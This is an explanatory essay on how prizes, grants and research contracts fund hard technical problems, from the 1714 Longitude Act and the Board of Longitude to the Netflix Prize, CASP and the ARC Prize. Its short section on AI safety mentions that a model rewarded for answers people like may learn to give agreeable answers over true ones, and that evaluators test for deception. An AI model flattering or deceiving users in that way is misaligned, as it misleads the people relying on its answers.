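# Prizes, grants and contracts for research on hard technical problems

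## What a prize, a grant and a contract each pay for

Governments, foundations and companies can fund work on a hard technical problem with a prize, which pays for a result once someone has produced it, or a grant, which pays people while they work. Research contracts cover a range between the two. Economists call money paid in advance for work push funding, and money paid afterwards for results pull funding. In her literature review *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Heidi Williams also counts patents as pull funding, because they reward only inventors who succeed.

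Prizes are a small part of US federal spending on research and development. The government spends roughly $150 billion a year, according to *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers to fifteen ways of spending that money. *Federal Prize Competitions* (2018), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, cites an official estimate that federal agencies had offered a little over $280 million in prize money in total since 2010.

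### Prizes

An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance, either for meeting a stated target or for the best entry by a deadline. Entrants, who may be individuals or teams, usually pay their own costs. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel prize, rewards past work that nobody specified in advance.

A funder can offer a reward in advance only for a need it already recognises. Some valuable ideas meet a need that no sponsor had noticed until somebody had the idea, and Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, argue that the terms of a reward for such ideas can only be set afterwards. The distinction is not always clear in practice. In 2002 Google announced a prize for a program that did something interesting with its stored web pages, leaving entrants to think of the need. The winner combined the pages with census address data so that users could limit a search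 to one area.

Some inducement prizes go to the first entrant to reach a target, and the sponsor keeps the money if nobody does. Clancy and colleagues call these absolute prizes and give the example of the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. In 1714, the British government offered rewards for a way of finding longitude at sea, which also depended on reaching a target.

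Other sponsors offer a relative prize, which goes to whoever has done best by a set date. A sponsor who promises only to give the money to somebody does not need a target precise enough for a court to enforce. As Maurer and Scotchmer explain, such a sponsor cannot save money by refusing to pay, and so has no reason to pick anyone but the entrant who came closest to the stated aim. The drawback is that the sponsor has to pay even if the best entry is poor. Some competitions mix the two rules by comparing only the entries that meet a fixed target. DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a set desert course.

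### Grants, contracts and standing funding

A grant is money that a funder pays before or during research, without requiring the researcher to deliver a specified result. Some grants support one project with a defined question and method. For instance, a US National Science Foundation programme on digital libraries supported the work at Stanford that became the basis of Google's search engine. Other grants support a person and let that person choose which problems to work on, like the seven-year renewable awards that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, gives its investigators.

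A research contract pays a chosen team to do specified work or deliver a specified product. US law separates contracts from grants by purpose. Under the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), a federal agency uses a contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's own benefit. It uses a grant when it wants to support a wider public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be substantially involved, the law requires a cooperative agreement instead. Private funders can draw the line elsewhere, but it is still useful to distinguish buying work from supporting it.

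Research contracts differ in what they require of the contractor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* (2026), the rulebook for US government research contracts, distinguishes two forms. In a level-of-effort contract, the team provides a stated amount of technical work and a report on the results. In a task-completion contract, it often has to produce a tangible item that meets a performance specification. NASA's $247.5 million contract with Lockheed Martin to design and test a quiet supersonic aircraft requires deliverables.

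A contract's pricing matters as much as its wording. Under cost reimbursement, the funder pays the contractor's allowable costs as they arise. Under a firm fixed price, the funder pays the same sum whatever the work costs, which places the maximum risk on the contractor, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.2*. US agencies generally prefer fixed prices but usually reimburse costs for research, because nobody can write precise specifications or estimate costs with much confidence. A 2026 rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* requires agency heads to approve a written justification for large contracts without a firm price for a defined result, but it exempts research and development contracts.

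Standing funding is any mix of grants, contracts or salaries that researchers can expect to continue, or to win again, over many years. A contract that a funder keeps renewing is standing funding, unlike a single two-year grant. The US government's federally funded research and development centres clearly have standing funding. Universities, nonprofits or firms run them under agreements of up to five years, which the sponsoring agency can renew after a review. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* encourages long relationships with these centres on the ground that continuity attracts good staff.

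Two other arrangements combine features of these types of funding. With a milestone payment, the funder releases part of the money when a team shows an intermediate result. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, or to subsidise purchases of it.

### Paying for results and paying for effort

Prizes, grants and contracts all have to deal with two problems. The funder knows less than the researchers about how able they are and how promising their idea is. Once the work begins, the funder also cannot easily see how hard they are trying. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. *Push or Pull* (Rietzke and Chen, 2016) models both. In its model, the researcher knows the project's prospects better than the funder, who can observe only some of what goes into the work. The published version cites the economist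 Michael Kremer's worry that push funding may finance projects unlikely to succeed and give researchers little reason to do work that nobody can see.

Maurer and Scotchmer argue that a funder can't solve this problem by repaying whatever the research cost. The relevant cost is the least the result could have been achieved for, but a researcher's accounts show only what he or she spent, which might include a beach trip claimed as a conference. Laboratories also share staff and equipment among many projects, and even the researcher may not know how to divide those costs.

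A funder who pays only for results doesn't have to answer these questions. A team that privately doubts its chances has a reason to stay out, and one that slacks loses its own money. The appeal of paying for results depends first on whether the funder can specify what it wants. Clancy and colleagues note that "Work to improve pandemic preparedness" is good enough for a grant, since it marks out an area to work in, but that paying on results would require something more like a universal vaccine at least 75 percent effective against two genera of coronavirus. With a vaguer target, the funder could declare that a successful entrant had fallen short and keep the money. Entrants who foresee this will invest too little or not enter. Mathematics offers unusually clear targets. There was once a prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which leaves little room for argument over what counts. Basic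 science seldom offers such targets, and Williams reports wide agreement that prizes and other pull funding typically cannot support it, because nobody can define the desired discovery beforehand.

Most attempts at a hard problem fail, and under a prize the entrants bear the losses. Maurer and Scotchmer cite a drug industry estimate that fewer than one in five development efforts yields a successful drug. If each effort costs $10 million and one in five succeeds, the reward for success must be at least $50 million for an entrant to expect to break even. A large company can spread that risk across many projects, but a small team with one project may not survive a loss. At a National Academies workshop, *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), the contest researcher Philip Brookins asked whether losing entrants, who have already used time and materials, might stop entering, and suggested that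 sponsors consider reimbursing more of them.

Even a team willing to take the risk needs money to live on until the prize arrives. Firms, startups and university laboratories generally pay more for capital than governments do. Suppose, for illustration, that a team spends $1 million now and hopes to collect a prize in five years. If its capital costs 12 percent a year, it needs about $1.76 million to break even. A government that borrowed the $1 million at 4 percent and paid it up front would owe about $1.22 million after five years. Clancy and colleagues add that the teams with the best approach may have no savings or investors. Paying for results makes each remaining entrant work harder, but it can lower the overall chance of a solution if it keeps out enough good teams.

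Paying for effort avoids the wait and puts most of the risk on the funder. It works better the more the funder can learn about the people it pays. If track records, proposals and expert review reliably indicate ability, the funder can choose good teams directly. It then does not need to compensate them for the risk of losing a competition, and it can prevent teams from duplicating each other's work.

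Checking on effort afterwards is harder, and grants and contracts deal with it differently. A grant-giver usually cannot get the money back from someone who achieves nothing, but it can refuse that person's next application. Maurer and Scotchmer show that this threat is enough to motivate researchers who expect to have plenty more ideas worth funding. It does little to motivate someone who has only one such idea. A contract allows closer supervision. When a US agency contracts with a university or nonprofit for research that neither side can define precisely, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the contractor to get approval before changing the lead researcher, the phenomenon under study, the objectives or the method. It also requires research contractors in general to supply technical reports.

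Clancy and colleagues argue that the choice depends largely on whether the funder can describe the problem, specify a solution and identify capable teams. A funder who can do all three can use any of the mechanisms, including project grants and contracts to buy a product. An absolute prize suits a funder who can specify the solution but cannot tell which teams are good. For a funder who can only describe the problem, they suggest a relative prize, which needs neither a fixed target nor a chosen team. They treat each ability as all or nothing for convenience, but acknowledge that it is a matter of degree.

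Jason Crusan, who used all of these tools at NASA, told the National Academies workshop that fixed-price contracts had worked best when the agency could specify deliverables and dates. He said prizes had worked best when it could state a problem clearly and private customers might also want the solution.

The usual terms of each arrangement are as follows, though individual programmes depart from them.

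| | When the funder pays | Who bears the cost of failure | Who chooses the method | What the funder must check | What happens when the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inducement prize** | After an entrant reaches the target, or after judging at the deadline | The entrants, including all those who lose | The entrant | Whether an entry meets the target, or which entry is best | The winner collects the money, and the funder owes nothing more |
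| **Grant** | Before or during the work | Mostly the funder | The researcher, within the terms of the grant | The proposal and the applicant beforehand; the record before any new grant | The grant runs out, and the researcher can apply for another |
| **Research contract** | As costs arise, or at agreed points up to delivery | The funder under cost reimbursement; the contractor under a fixed price | The contractor, within the work statement and sometimes subject to approval | Costs, reports and any product due | The contractor hands over the report or product, and the funder may renew or order more |

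### AI safety, alignment and evaluation

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. The language models behind today's chatbots learn from huge quantities of text and from feedback on their answers. Developers do not write out the models' behaviour rule by rule, and cannot reliably predict it by reading the code. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. For example, if people reward a model in training for answers they like, it may learn to give agreeable answers instead of true ones.

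Evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how dangerous it is. An evaluator might give a model a long programming job, ask it for help with a weapon, or stage a situation in which it could gain by deceiving its user. Such tests can reveal a fault, but a clean result covers only the situations the evaluator tried. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a funder can describe without being able to specify the solution, since a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks without knowing what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one.

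## How science funding moved from prizes to grants, 1714 to 1914

In the eighteenth century prizes were a common way to pay for basic research, and grants were rare. By the late nineteenth century new government money for science in Britain and Prussia mostly came as grants, according to the economist Robin Hanson's *Patterns of Patronage* (1998). Money from the most famous prize of the period, the British reward for finding longitude at sea, was already being used for something like research grants by 1737.

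### The Longitude Act of 1714

A navigator could find latitude by measuring how high the sun or a star stood above the horizon. Longitude was harder, because it depended on knowing the time at a distant reference point. The earth turns through 15 degrees an hour, so if noon on a ship comes an hour after noon in London, the ship is 15 degrees west of London. One method was to carry a clock that kept London time throughout a voyage, despite the rolling of the ship and changes in temperature. Another was to measure the moon's distance from a known star and look up the London time at which the two should be that far apart. In 1714 nobody could build a good enough clock or predict the moon's position accurately enough.

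Spain, Venice and Holland had all spent heavily on the problem of finding longitude at sea and eventually given up, as the economic historian Zorina Khan (2015) notes in *Inventing Prizes*. In 1713 the mathematicians William Whiston and Humphry Ditton began campaigning for a British reward, which they hoped to win with a scheme in which ships anchored at known longitudes would fire signals for passing sailors to see and hear. Isaac Newton advised Parliament that several older ideas were sound in theory but difficult to carry out.

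Parliament passed the Longitude Act in July 1714, offering rewards for any method that found longitude accurately enough. A method accurate to within one degree of a great circle, or 60 geographical miles, would earn £10,000. The reward rose to £15,000 for accuracy to within 40 miles and £20,000 for accuracy to within 30. The top reward was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to *Book spotlight* (2025), a newsletter article from the American Institute of Physics.

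According to the historian Alexi Baker's *Finding latitude in longitude* (2014), half the money was due once the judges agreed that the method could protect ships within 80 miles of the shore, where the danger was greatest, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies. The judges could also give smaller rewards for methods that missed all three levels but were still useful. If five of them thought a proposal promising, they could have the Navy's Treasurer release up to £2,000 in total for trials. Parliament had therefore provided a small budget for paying in advance as well as large rewards for results.

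The judges were about two dozen Commissioners, including politicians, naval officers and astronomers. Parliament gave them no staff and did not describe them as a single body, so most inventors still approached the Astronomer Royal, the Royal Society or the Admiralty. The Commissioners' first known meeting was in 1737, 23 years after the Act. By then, individual Commissioners had rejected more than a hundred poor proposals, according to Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022).

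### Three decades of advances to John Harrison

The meeting was about a clock made by John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. Harrison had come to London in the late 1720s looking for support and the reward. His first sea clock, now called H1, went on a trial voyage to Lisbon in 1736. On the way home, he correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were sixty miles off course.

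Eight Commissioners met on 30 June 1737 and agreed to give Harrison £500 to build a better clock, with £250 in advance. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude found*, he finished H2 within the two years he had promised, but he discovered a fundamental flaw and never sent it to sea. He then spent nineteen years on H3 but had trouble getting it to keep time as accurately as he needed. The Commissioners kept paying him anyway, typically about £500 every three or four years. Royal Museums Greenwich (2010) calls these payments research grants in effect. Whiston, who had campaigned for the longitude reward, also received £500 in 1741 for providing instruments.

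Unlike Harrison's earlier timekeepers, H4, which he built in the 1750s, looked like a large pocket watch and ticked five times a second. His son William took it to Jamaica on a trial that began in 1761, but the Commissioners judged this test insufficient and ordered another. On the voyage to Barbados in 1764, the watch's error was 39.2 seconds, equivalent to 9.8 miles. That was less than a third of the error allowed for the £20,000 reward.

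Works in Progress argues that Harrison could make his method work only because the Commissioners steadily advanced him money. That is plausible for H2, H3 and H4, but he built H1 before they paid him anything. *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) studies a new dataset of marine chronometer inventors. It argues that the prize attracted key inventors while the progress payments helped fund research. It also finds that inventors often took out patents, which the Act did not forbid, and argues that patents encouraged them to disclose their methods.

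An earlier version of the work, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (Nicholas 2015), reported that the timing of the progress payments had no systematic effect on entry or patenting. The two versions can both be right, since such payments may keep existing inventors at work without attracting new ones. Patenting rose further after the Board closed, as makers continued to refine the chronometer.

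### The dispute over the reward

In February 1765 the Commissioners accepted that H4 had met the strictest accuracy limit, but they proposed paying Harrison only £10,000 of the £20,000 reward once he had explained how the watch worked. He would receive the other £10,000, less the advances he had already received, when other makers had shown they could produce similar timekeepers. Parliament made these conditions law that May. Harrison protested that he had already earned the full sum under the 1714 Act and that the Commissioners had changed the rules.

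The Act had asked for a method that was "practicable and useful at sea". A watch that had taken an exceptional craftsman decades to develop might not be much use to a navy if nobody else could make one. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, none of the Commissioners in 1765 doubted H4's accuracy, but they doubted whether Harrison had given them a practicable solution. They also wanted to publish his methods, which he preferred to protect.

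Parliament had been easier to satisfy in 1740, when it paid Joanna Stephens £5,000 for a bladder-stone remedy containing soap and calcined snails. The trial involved four patients, and only two of the 28 trustees dissented.

Harrison explained H4 and received £7,500 in 1765. He appealed to King George III for the rest, and Parliament granted him £8,750 in 1773. By then he had received about £23,000 since 1737, more than the largest reward in the Act, but the Commissioners never declared that he had won the £20,000. Khan writes that nobody ever officially won the longitude prize. The historian Simon Schaffer (2014) points out in *Chronometers, charts, charisma* that people in the eighteenth century rarely used the phrase "Longitude Prize". The money often compensated claimants for their costs.

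### How the Board became a funding agency

Like Harrison, the German mathematician Tobias Mayer solved the problem. His accurate tables of the moon's motion reached the Commissioners in 1755. His case is weak evidence that the reward attracted talent, since he was born nine years after Parliament announced it and sent his results to Britain only after his friends had repeatedly urged him to. In 1765 the Commissioners paid his widow £3,000.

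Mayer's tables needed continuing work before sailors could use them. Nevil Maskelyne, who became Astronomer Royal in 1765, used the tables to produce the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of the moon's predicted positions. The Commissioners, increasingly known as the Board of Longitude, paid people to calculate, check and publish it every year from 1767. They also hired a secretary in the 1760s, and from 1774 new laws widened their responsibilities.

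Cambridge University Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* documents how broad the Board's work became. The Board sent astronomers on James Cook's Pacific voyages to test both the watch and the lunar method. It supported improvements to chronometers, compasses and optical instruments, and in 1822 it agreed to back a new observatory at the Cape of Good Hope. It still used prizes as well, administering new rewards for Arctic exploration from 1818.

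The Board spent about £157,000 before Parliament abolished it in 1828, according to the historian Derek Howse's calculations, which Cambridge University Library reproduces. Only about a third of this, £53,000, went on rewards, and some of those were really repayments of costs. Publications cost £45,000, of which sales brought back £26,000. Expeditions and experiments cost £23,000, and overheads and salaries £36,000.

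Works in Progress compares the Board of Longitude to DARPA or the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. The comparison fits the decades after 1765 well. Before then, the Board had spent little on anyone but Harrison, so it was more like a patron with one long-term grantee.

### The Montyon bequest in France

The Paris Academy of Sciences managed more prize money than any other scientific society. Private donors supplied most of it, while the French crown separately supported the Academy's resident researchers. In a typical competition, the Academy set a question and a deadline, then gave a prize for the best answer.

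In 1820 the will of Baron Montyon endowed two very large annual prizes, one for making an industrial process less unhealthy and the other for improving medicine or surgery. The Academy obtained royal permission to depart from the will. According to Hanson, it used the money for its journal, for awards to past work and for grants, which it still called prizes to avoid legal challenges. From the 1850s many of these grants went to research unrelated to medicine.

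Between 1831 and 1850, the Academy made smaller payments, which it called "encouragements", to promising researchers who had not yet established themselves. A grand prize could support only one winner, but the Academy could divide the same money among several people. The economists Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li, in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The first recorded scientific grant system?*, describe these payments as the earliest recorded grant system, although the longitude Commissioners had begun paying Harrison on similar terms in 1737.

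The process was informal, and the Academy did not publish the names of early recipients in its proceedings. Azoulay and Li say it still apparently avoided corruption, but Hanson says the Academy often kept awards secret to escape criticism while claiming to publish every decision.

Throughout the century, many donors preferred to fund a single large prize rather than the small grants the Academy favored. The Academy pressed them by refusing bequests whose terms it considered too restrictive, and by the late nineteenth century most new bequests were for grants or for general awards for past work.

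### The British Association and the Royal Society

In Britain, too, the founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, a new society funded by its members' subscriptions, announced a plan for prize competitions in 1831, but the Association's leaders set up grants instead. Most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders, according to a history of the Association by Jack Morrell and Arnold Thackray that Hanson cites. Leading scientists liked grants because they came with fewer rules and could be renewed.

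The Royal Society began to manage government grants in 1849, but not all scientists welcomed them. When the state increased the funding in 1850 and again in 1876, the Society's president at the time privately worried about favouritism and bureaucracy. But Prussia's defeat of France in 1871 had made the British and the French afraid of falling behind state-funded German science, and their governments spent considerably more on research in the 1870s. In 1900 the Royal Society announced that it would accept no more bequests for prizes for past achievements.

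### Did science need grants, or did scientists prefer them?

Historians of science have mostly explained the change by arguing that grants worked better. Research equipment became more expensive during the nineteenth century, and more researchers were professionals without private fortunes, who needed money before they started. Maurice Crosland and Antonio Galvez, who studied the French Academy's grants up to 1914, argue that the cost of apparatus kept people out of prize competitions and made prizes elitist. Roy MacLeod thought that the Royal Society's experience with privately funded medals had shown that these failed, and that the government's task was to fund grants. Harry Paul wrote that a grant bought more research for the same money.

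Crosland (1979), in *From prizes to grants in the support of scientific research in France*, defended the Academy's evasion of its donors' wishes. According to Hanson, Crosland thought the evasion was necessary because the Academy's leaders understood science better than the donors did.

One weak argument for grants at the time was that prize winners did not have to spend their winnings on further research. Hanson replies that a prize encourages research when the funder announces it, because that is when people decide whether to enter. Similarly, a car buyer loses nothing if the seller spends the money on something other than making another car. Hanson takes more seriously the arguments that prizes put too much risk on researchers and require donors to know in advance what they want.

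Hanson's own explanation starts with the leaders of scientific societies, whom donors usually relied on to run the prizes they funded. Traditional competitions limited what these leaders could do because entries were anonymous, judges could not win, and the prize went to work on a stated question. Awards for past work in a broad field gave them more freedom. Grants gave them still more, since they could fund the same colleagues repeatedly and require little account of how the money was spent. Hanson suggests that governments were especially likely to give in to leaders who wanted this freedom.

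The British Association is good evidence for his account. The advances paid for longitude work fit the historians' account better, because for nearly thirty years most of the money went to a provincial clockmaker who was not a Commissioner and clearly needed it to continue his work.

### Hanson's test on 135 societies

Hanson tried to separate the competing explanations with data from the eighteenth century, before most of the change took place. He reasoned that if grants spread simply because they were better, there was no particular reason for them to appear first under one type of patron. If professional science required grants, the more scientific societies should have adopted them early. If the patron mattered, societies with the kind of patron that dominates science today should already have been using grants.

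The data came from a survey of 135 scientific societies by the historian James McClellan. Hanson counted prizes and medals as paying for results, and salaried researchers, pensions and expeditions as paying for effort. He left out libraries, observatories and other overheads. He found that 32 societies paid only for results, 5 paid only for effort, 15 did both and 83 did neither.

Hanson then classified the patrons. Non-local government support meant money from a crown, a national legislature or a provincial government, or income from a state-granted monopoly. A second category covered government patrons without a single ruler, such as the Venetian Senate and the provincial assemblies of France. He thought local governments and autocrats would find it easier to resist pressure from scientific insiders. As a proxy for professionalism, he used McClellan's estimates of how much of each society's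 activity was scientific, which were available for 91 societies.

The model was a multinomial logit, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a given payment pattern compared with paying for neither effort nor results. Each coefficient below is the change in the natural log of those odds when the factor rises by one unit, with the standard error in brackets.

| Factor | Effort only | Both | Results only |
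|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-local government patrons | 3.18 (1.76) | 2.18 (1.04) | −1.20 (0.79) |
| Number of non-autocratic government patrons | 2.05 (1.69) | −1.50 (1.66) | 0.38 (1.35) |
| Number of patrons of any kind | −0.48 (1.50) | 1.60 (0.69) | 2.36 (0.62) |
| Share of activity devoted to science, from 0 to 1 | −1.13 (2.07) | −0.57 (1.50) | −4.00 (1.37) |

Having a non-local government patron, rather than another kind, multiplied a society's odds of paying only for effort by about 24 (a coefficient of 3.18). The more scientific societies were much less likely to pay only for results, but no more likely to pay only for effort. Hanson concludes that professional science may help explain why prizes declined, while the change in patrons may better explain why grants replaced them.

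He also used the model to predict how a modern funder would behave. Among wholly scientific societies that paid for effort or results, one whose only patron was a national, non-autocratic government had a predicted 83 percent chance of paying only for effort. With a private patron instead, the chance fell below 5 percent.

These figures rest on very few cases, since only five societies paid for effort alone, and all five had non-local government support. The 95 percent confidence interval around 3.18 runs from slightly below zero to above 6, so the effect could be very large or absent. Hanson reports the coefficient as significant at the 5 percent level, but he used a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect beforehand. The coefficient would narrowly miss significance at that level under the more usual two-tailed test.

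The evidence about non-autocratic governments is weaker still. Of the nine societies with such patrons, five paid only for results, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and just two paid only for effort. Hanson acknowledges that he cannot rule out there being no effect.

The categories also have problems. McClellan did not separate inducement prizes from recognition prizes, so Hanson's "results" group mixes the two. A society could also count as paying for neither because no record of its payments survived. The model correctly classified 59 of 91 societies, or 65 percent, while guessing "neither" for all 135 would have been right 61 percent of the time. A society's scientific share is also a poor measure of whether its members were professionals or how much their equipment cost, so the test barely addresses the historians' main argument.

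Hanson accepts that causation might run the other way, if societies that paid salaries attracted government patrons, and that governments might have preferred grants because grants were better. His data give reason to suspect that the patron mattered, but they cannot show that this was because leaders wanted discretion.

### Why prizes lost credibility

Another explanation, from Khan, is that many prizes were badly run. She argues that modern enthusiasm for prizes relies on a few famous stories that are often wrong. For example, Louis Daguerre never had a French patent on his photographic process, though economists have cited the French government's purchase of one in 1839 as a model for rewarding inventors while making their work free to all. He received a state pension after lobbying by François Arago, a politician who also helped to verify the invention. Daguerre then patented the process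 in England, although France had supposedly bought it for the whole world.

Other inventors solved the problem a sponsor had set but never received the prize. In 1775 the French Academy offered a prize for making soda from common salt. Nicolas Leblanc found a workable process, but the Academy never paid him, and the revolutionary government seized his factory. In 1810 Napoleon offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax. Philippe de Girard built one but was not paid, though his heirs later received a small pension.

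When a sponsor left such a prize unpaid, the public got the invention and the sponsor kept the money, but Khan argues that a sponsor can do this only so many times. Inventors who see a prize go unpaid will expect less from the next one, and fewer of them will spend years trying to win it.

Personal connections could also affect the amount an inventor received. Humphry Davy and George Stephenson both produced safety lamps for miners. Davy, who was well connected, received £2,000, while the uneducated Stephenson received 100 guineas. Because societies did not coordinate, the food preserver Nicolas Appert collected awards from several of them for the same discovery.

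Khan's survey also covers larger samples, including prizes at industrial exhibitions and awards by bodies such as the Royal Society of Arts. But her claim that unpaid prizes deter inventors rests mainly on reasoning about repeated dealings, and individual cases cannot show how many inventors chose not to compete. The longitude rewards give her claim little support. Harrison's quarrel with the Board was public and bitter, yet the Board's papers from the following decades contain many letters from inventors asking for rewards and sponsorship.

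## Setting a target and judging who has met it

John Harrison and the longitude Commissioners argued over whether an accurate watch was also useful, and any sponsor of an inducement prize can end up in a similar dispute. To avoid one, the sponsor needs a target that it can state before anyone knows the solution, that it can check cheaply, and that only a useful entry can meet.

These requirements often conflict. Usefulness may take years to show, while a score on a single test is quick to check, but something useless may score well. Economists distinguish between value that people in the field can observe and value that a court can verify. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that entrants will not trust a prize unless an enforcer can verify something about the merits of the invention, although a rough proxy may be enough. They add that a sponsor can build trust by paying repeatedly, as they think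 French sponsors of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries largely did. The experience of Leblanc and de Girard counts against this view of French sponsors, since both men solved the problems set for them in France and never received their prizes.

### Known needs and unforeseen ideas

Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish targeted prizes, which reward meeting a need stated in advance, from blue-sky prizes, which reward ideas nobody had asked for. Many sponsors have offered both. From the 1750s, London's Society of Arts advertised premiums for solving stated problems, such as how to clean chimneys without sending children up them. The Society also increasingly paid bounties for unsolicited inventions, according to Works in Progress.

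A blue-sky prize sets no target in advance, so its judges have to estimate what an idea is worth after seeing it. The economist Michael Kremer proposed estimating this value with an auction. The government would take over an inventor's patent and invite rival firms to bid for it, with a small chance that the highest bidder would have to buy it. That chance gives the firms a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. Otherwise, the government would make the invention free to all and pay the inventor its estimated value to society.

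Suppose an invention is worth $10 million a year to society, and a patent holder could capture half of that for twenty years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the patent is worth about $63 million, so rivals should bid about that much. To calculate the $10 million annual benefit from the bid, the government must know what share of the benefit a patent holder could capture. It would then pay the inventor $200 million, the value of that annual benefit if it lasts forever. The method also needs rivals who would buy the invention, so it would not work for a mathematical proof.

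A funder can also collect ideas before writing the target. In 1981 the US Air Force asked industry what its next fighter should be like, and the suggestions ranged from an ultralight aircraft to a 120,000-pound "battle cruiser". The Air Force combined the best ideas into a detailed specification for what became the F-22, and did not choose two firms to continue until 1986.

### Fixed thresholds and expert juries

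A fixed threshold lets entrants see whether they have won, and makes it hard for the sponsor to favour a friend or keep the money. It fails when the sponsor has described the problem badly, because an entry can then satisfy the wording without serving the purpose. The sponsor also has to guess how difficult the threshold should be. If it is too easy, the prize pays for something that was about to happen anyway, and if it is too hard, nobody tries.

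An expert jury can reject an entry that exploits the wording of the target. But juries are slow and expensive, and entrants have to trust them not to change the target, as Harrison thought the Commissioners had done. Juries can also be wrong, as were the 26 of 28 trustees who approved Joanna Stephens's snail-shell remedy.

Works in Progress argues that prizes work best on narrow problems where experts already know the possible approaches and the hard part is making one of them work. Sponsors can set sensible benchmarks for such problems. Few problems in AI alignment are like this, which is one reason contests in that field have relied mostly on judges.

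### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a better way to predict how its customers would rate films. It published about 100 million ratings from 480,000 customers, covering nearly 18,000 films, and withheld another 2.8 million for testing.

The measure was root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9525 stars on the final test, and the target was a 10 percent improvement, or 0.8572. Netflix used half of the hidden ratings to score entries on a public leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner, so that nobody could win by adjusting a system to fit the leaderboard.

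In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the Netflix Prize with an error of 0.8567. A rival team had the same error to four decimal places but submitted its entry about twenty minutes later.

Netflix never put the full winning system into use. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on its recommendations, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. The company had also begun streaming films, and it was learning more from what people watched than from their star ratings.

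The prize was still useful to Netflix. In 2007 it paid $50,000 to the leading team, whose entry blended 107 prediction methods. Netflix took the two best methods, rebuilt them to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and put them into service. Together they reduced the error to about 0.88, roughly three-quarters of the improvement the prize required. Entrants spent two more years achieving the rest of the improvement, because the prize was judged on accuracy, regardless of the cost of running the system.

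### CASP

The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, or CASP, is a contest to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It has taken place every two years since 1994. Works in Progress considers it a major success even though winners gain mainly prestige rather than a large cash prize.

For each round, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have determined, or soon will, but have not published. Teams receive only the proteins' sequences and submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many amino acids are close to their true positions. The organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's subsidiary DeepMind,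 had a median score of 92.4.

CASP avoided Netflix's problem because its measure was very close to what biologists wanted. A predicted protein shape that matches the real one is useful in itself, and nobody could have memorised the answers. When single proteins became easier to predict, the organisers focused more on groups of proteins and added other molecules such as RNA.

This progress depended on funding as well as the prestige of winning. Public grants supported the organisers and many academic entrants, Google paid for DeepMind's work, and the laboratories that supplied the test proteins had their own funding. CASP gave all these people a common target and a reliable way to compare their results.

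### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is an AI contest based on puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In the original puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar rather than how much it already knows.

The first annual contest, in 2024, offered a grand prize for solving 85 percent of a hidden set of puzzles. The winning entry solved 53.5 percent. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on a similar hidden set, but it used far more computing power than the contest allowed. The organisers introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best entry that year solved about 24 percent and earned its team $25,000, while the grand prize of $700,000 went unclaimed. By February 2026, a Google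 model had scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, again outside the contest.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the aim and the rules. The organisers reported at launch that people could solve all the games and that leading AI systems scored below 1 percent.

The large gap between the contest scores and the commercial models' scores is partly due to the rules. To keep the puzzles secret and costs low, the organisers run entries on their own limited hardware without internet access, and winners have to publish their code. This excludes the strongest commercial models. The prize therefore rewards cheap, open methods, which is worthwhile, but it does not measure what the best AI system can do. Replacing the test frequently also makes progress hard to track, since 24 percent on one version cannot be compared with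 53.5 percent on another. Tests of AI safety similarly become less useful over time and need replacing.

### The Clay Institute's million-dollar problems

Mathematics comes closest to meeting the requirements for a good target, since its problems are precise and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that these problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

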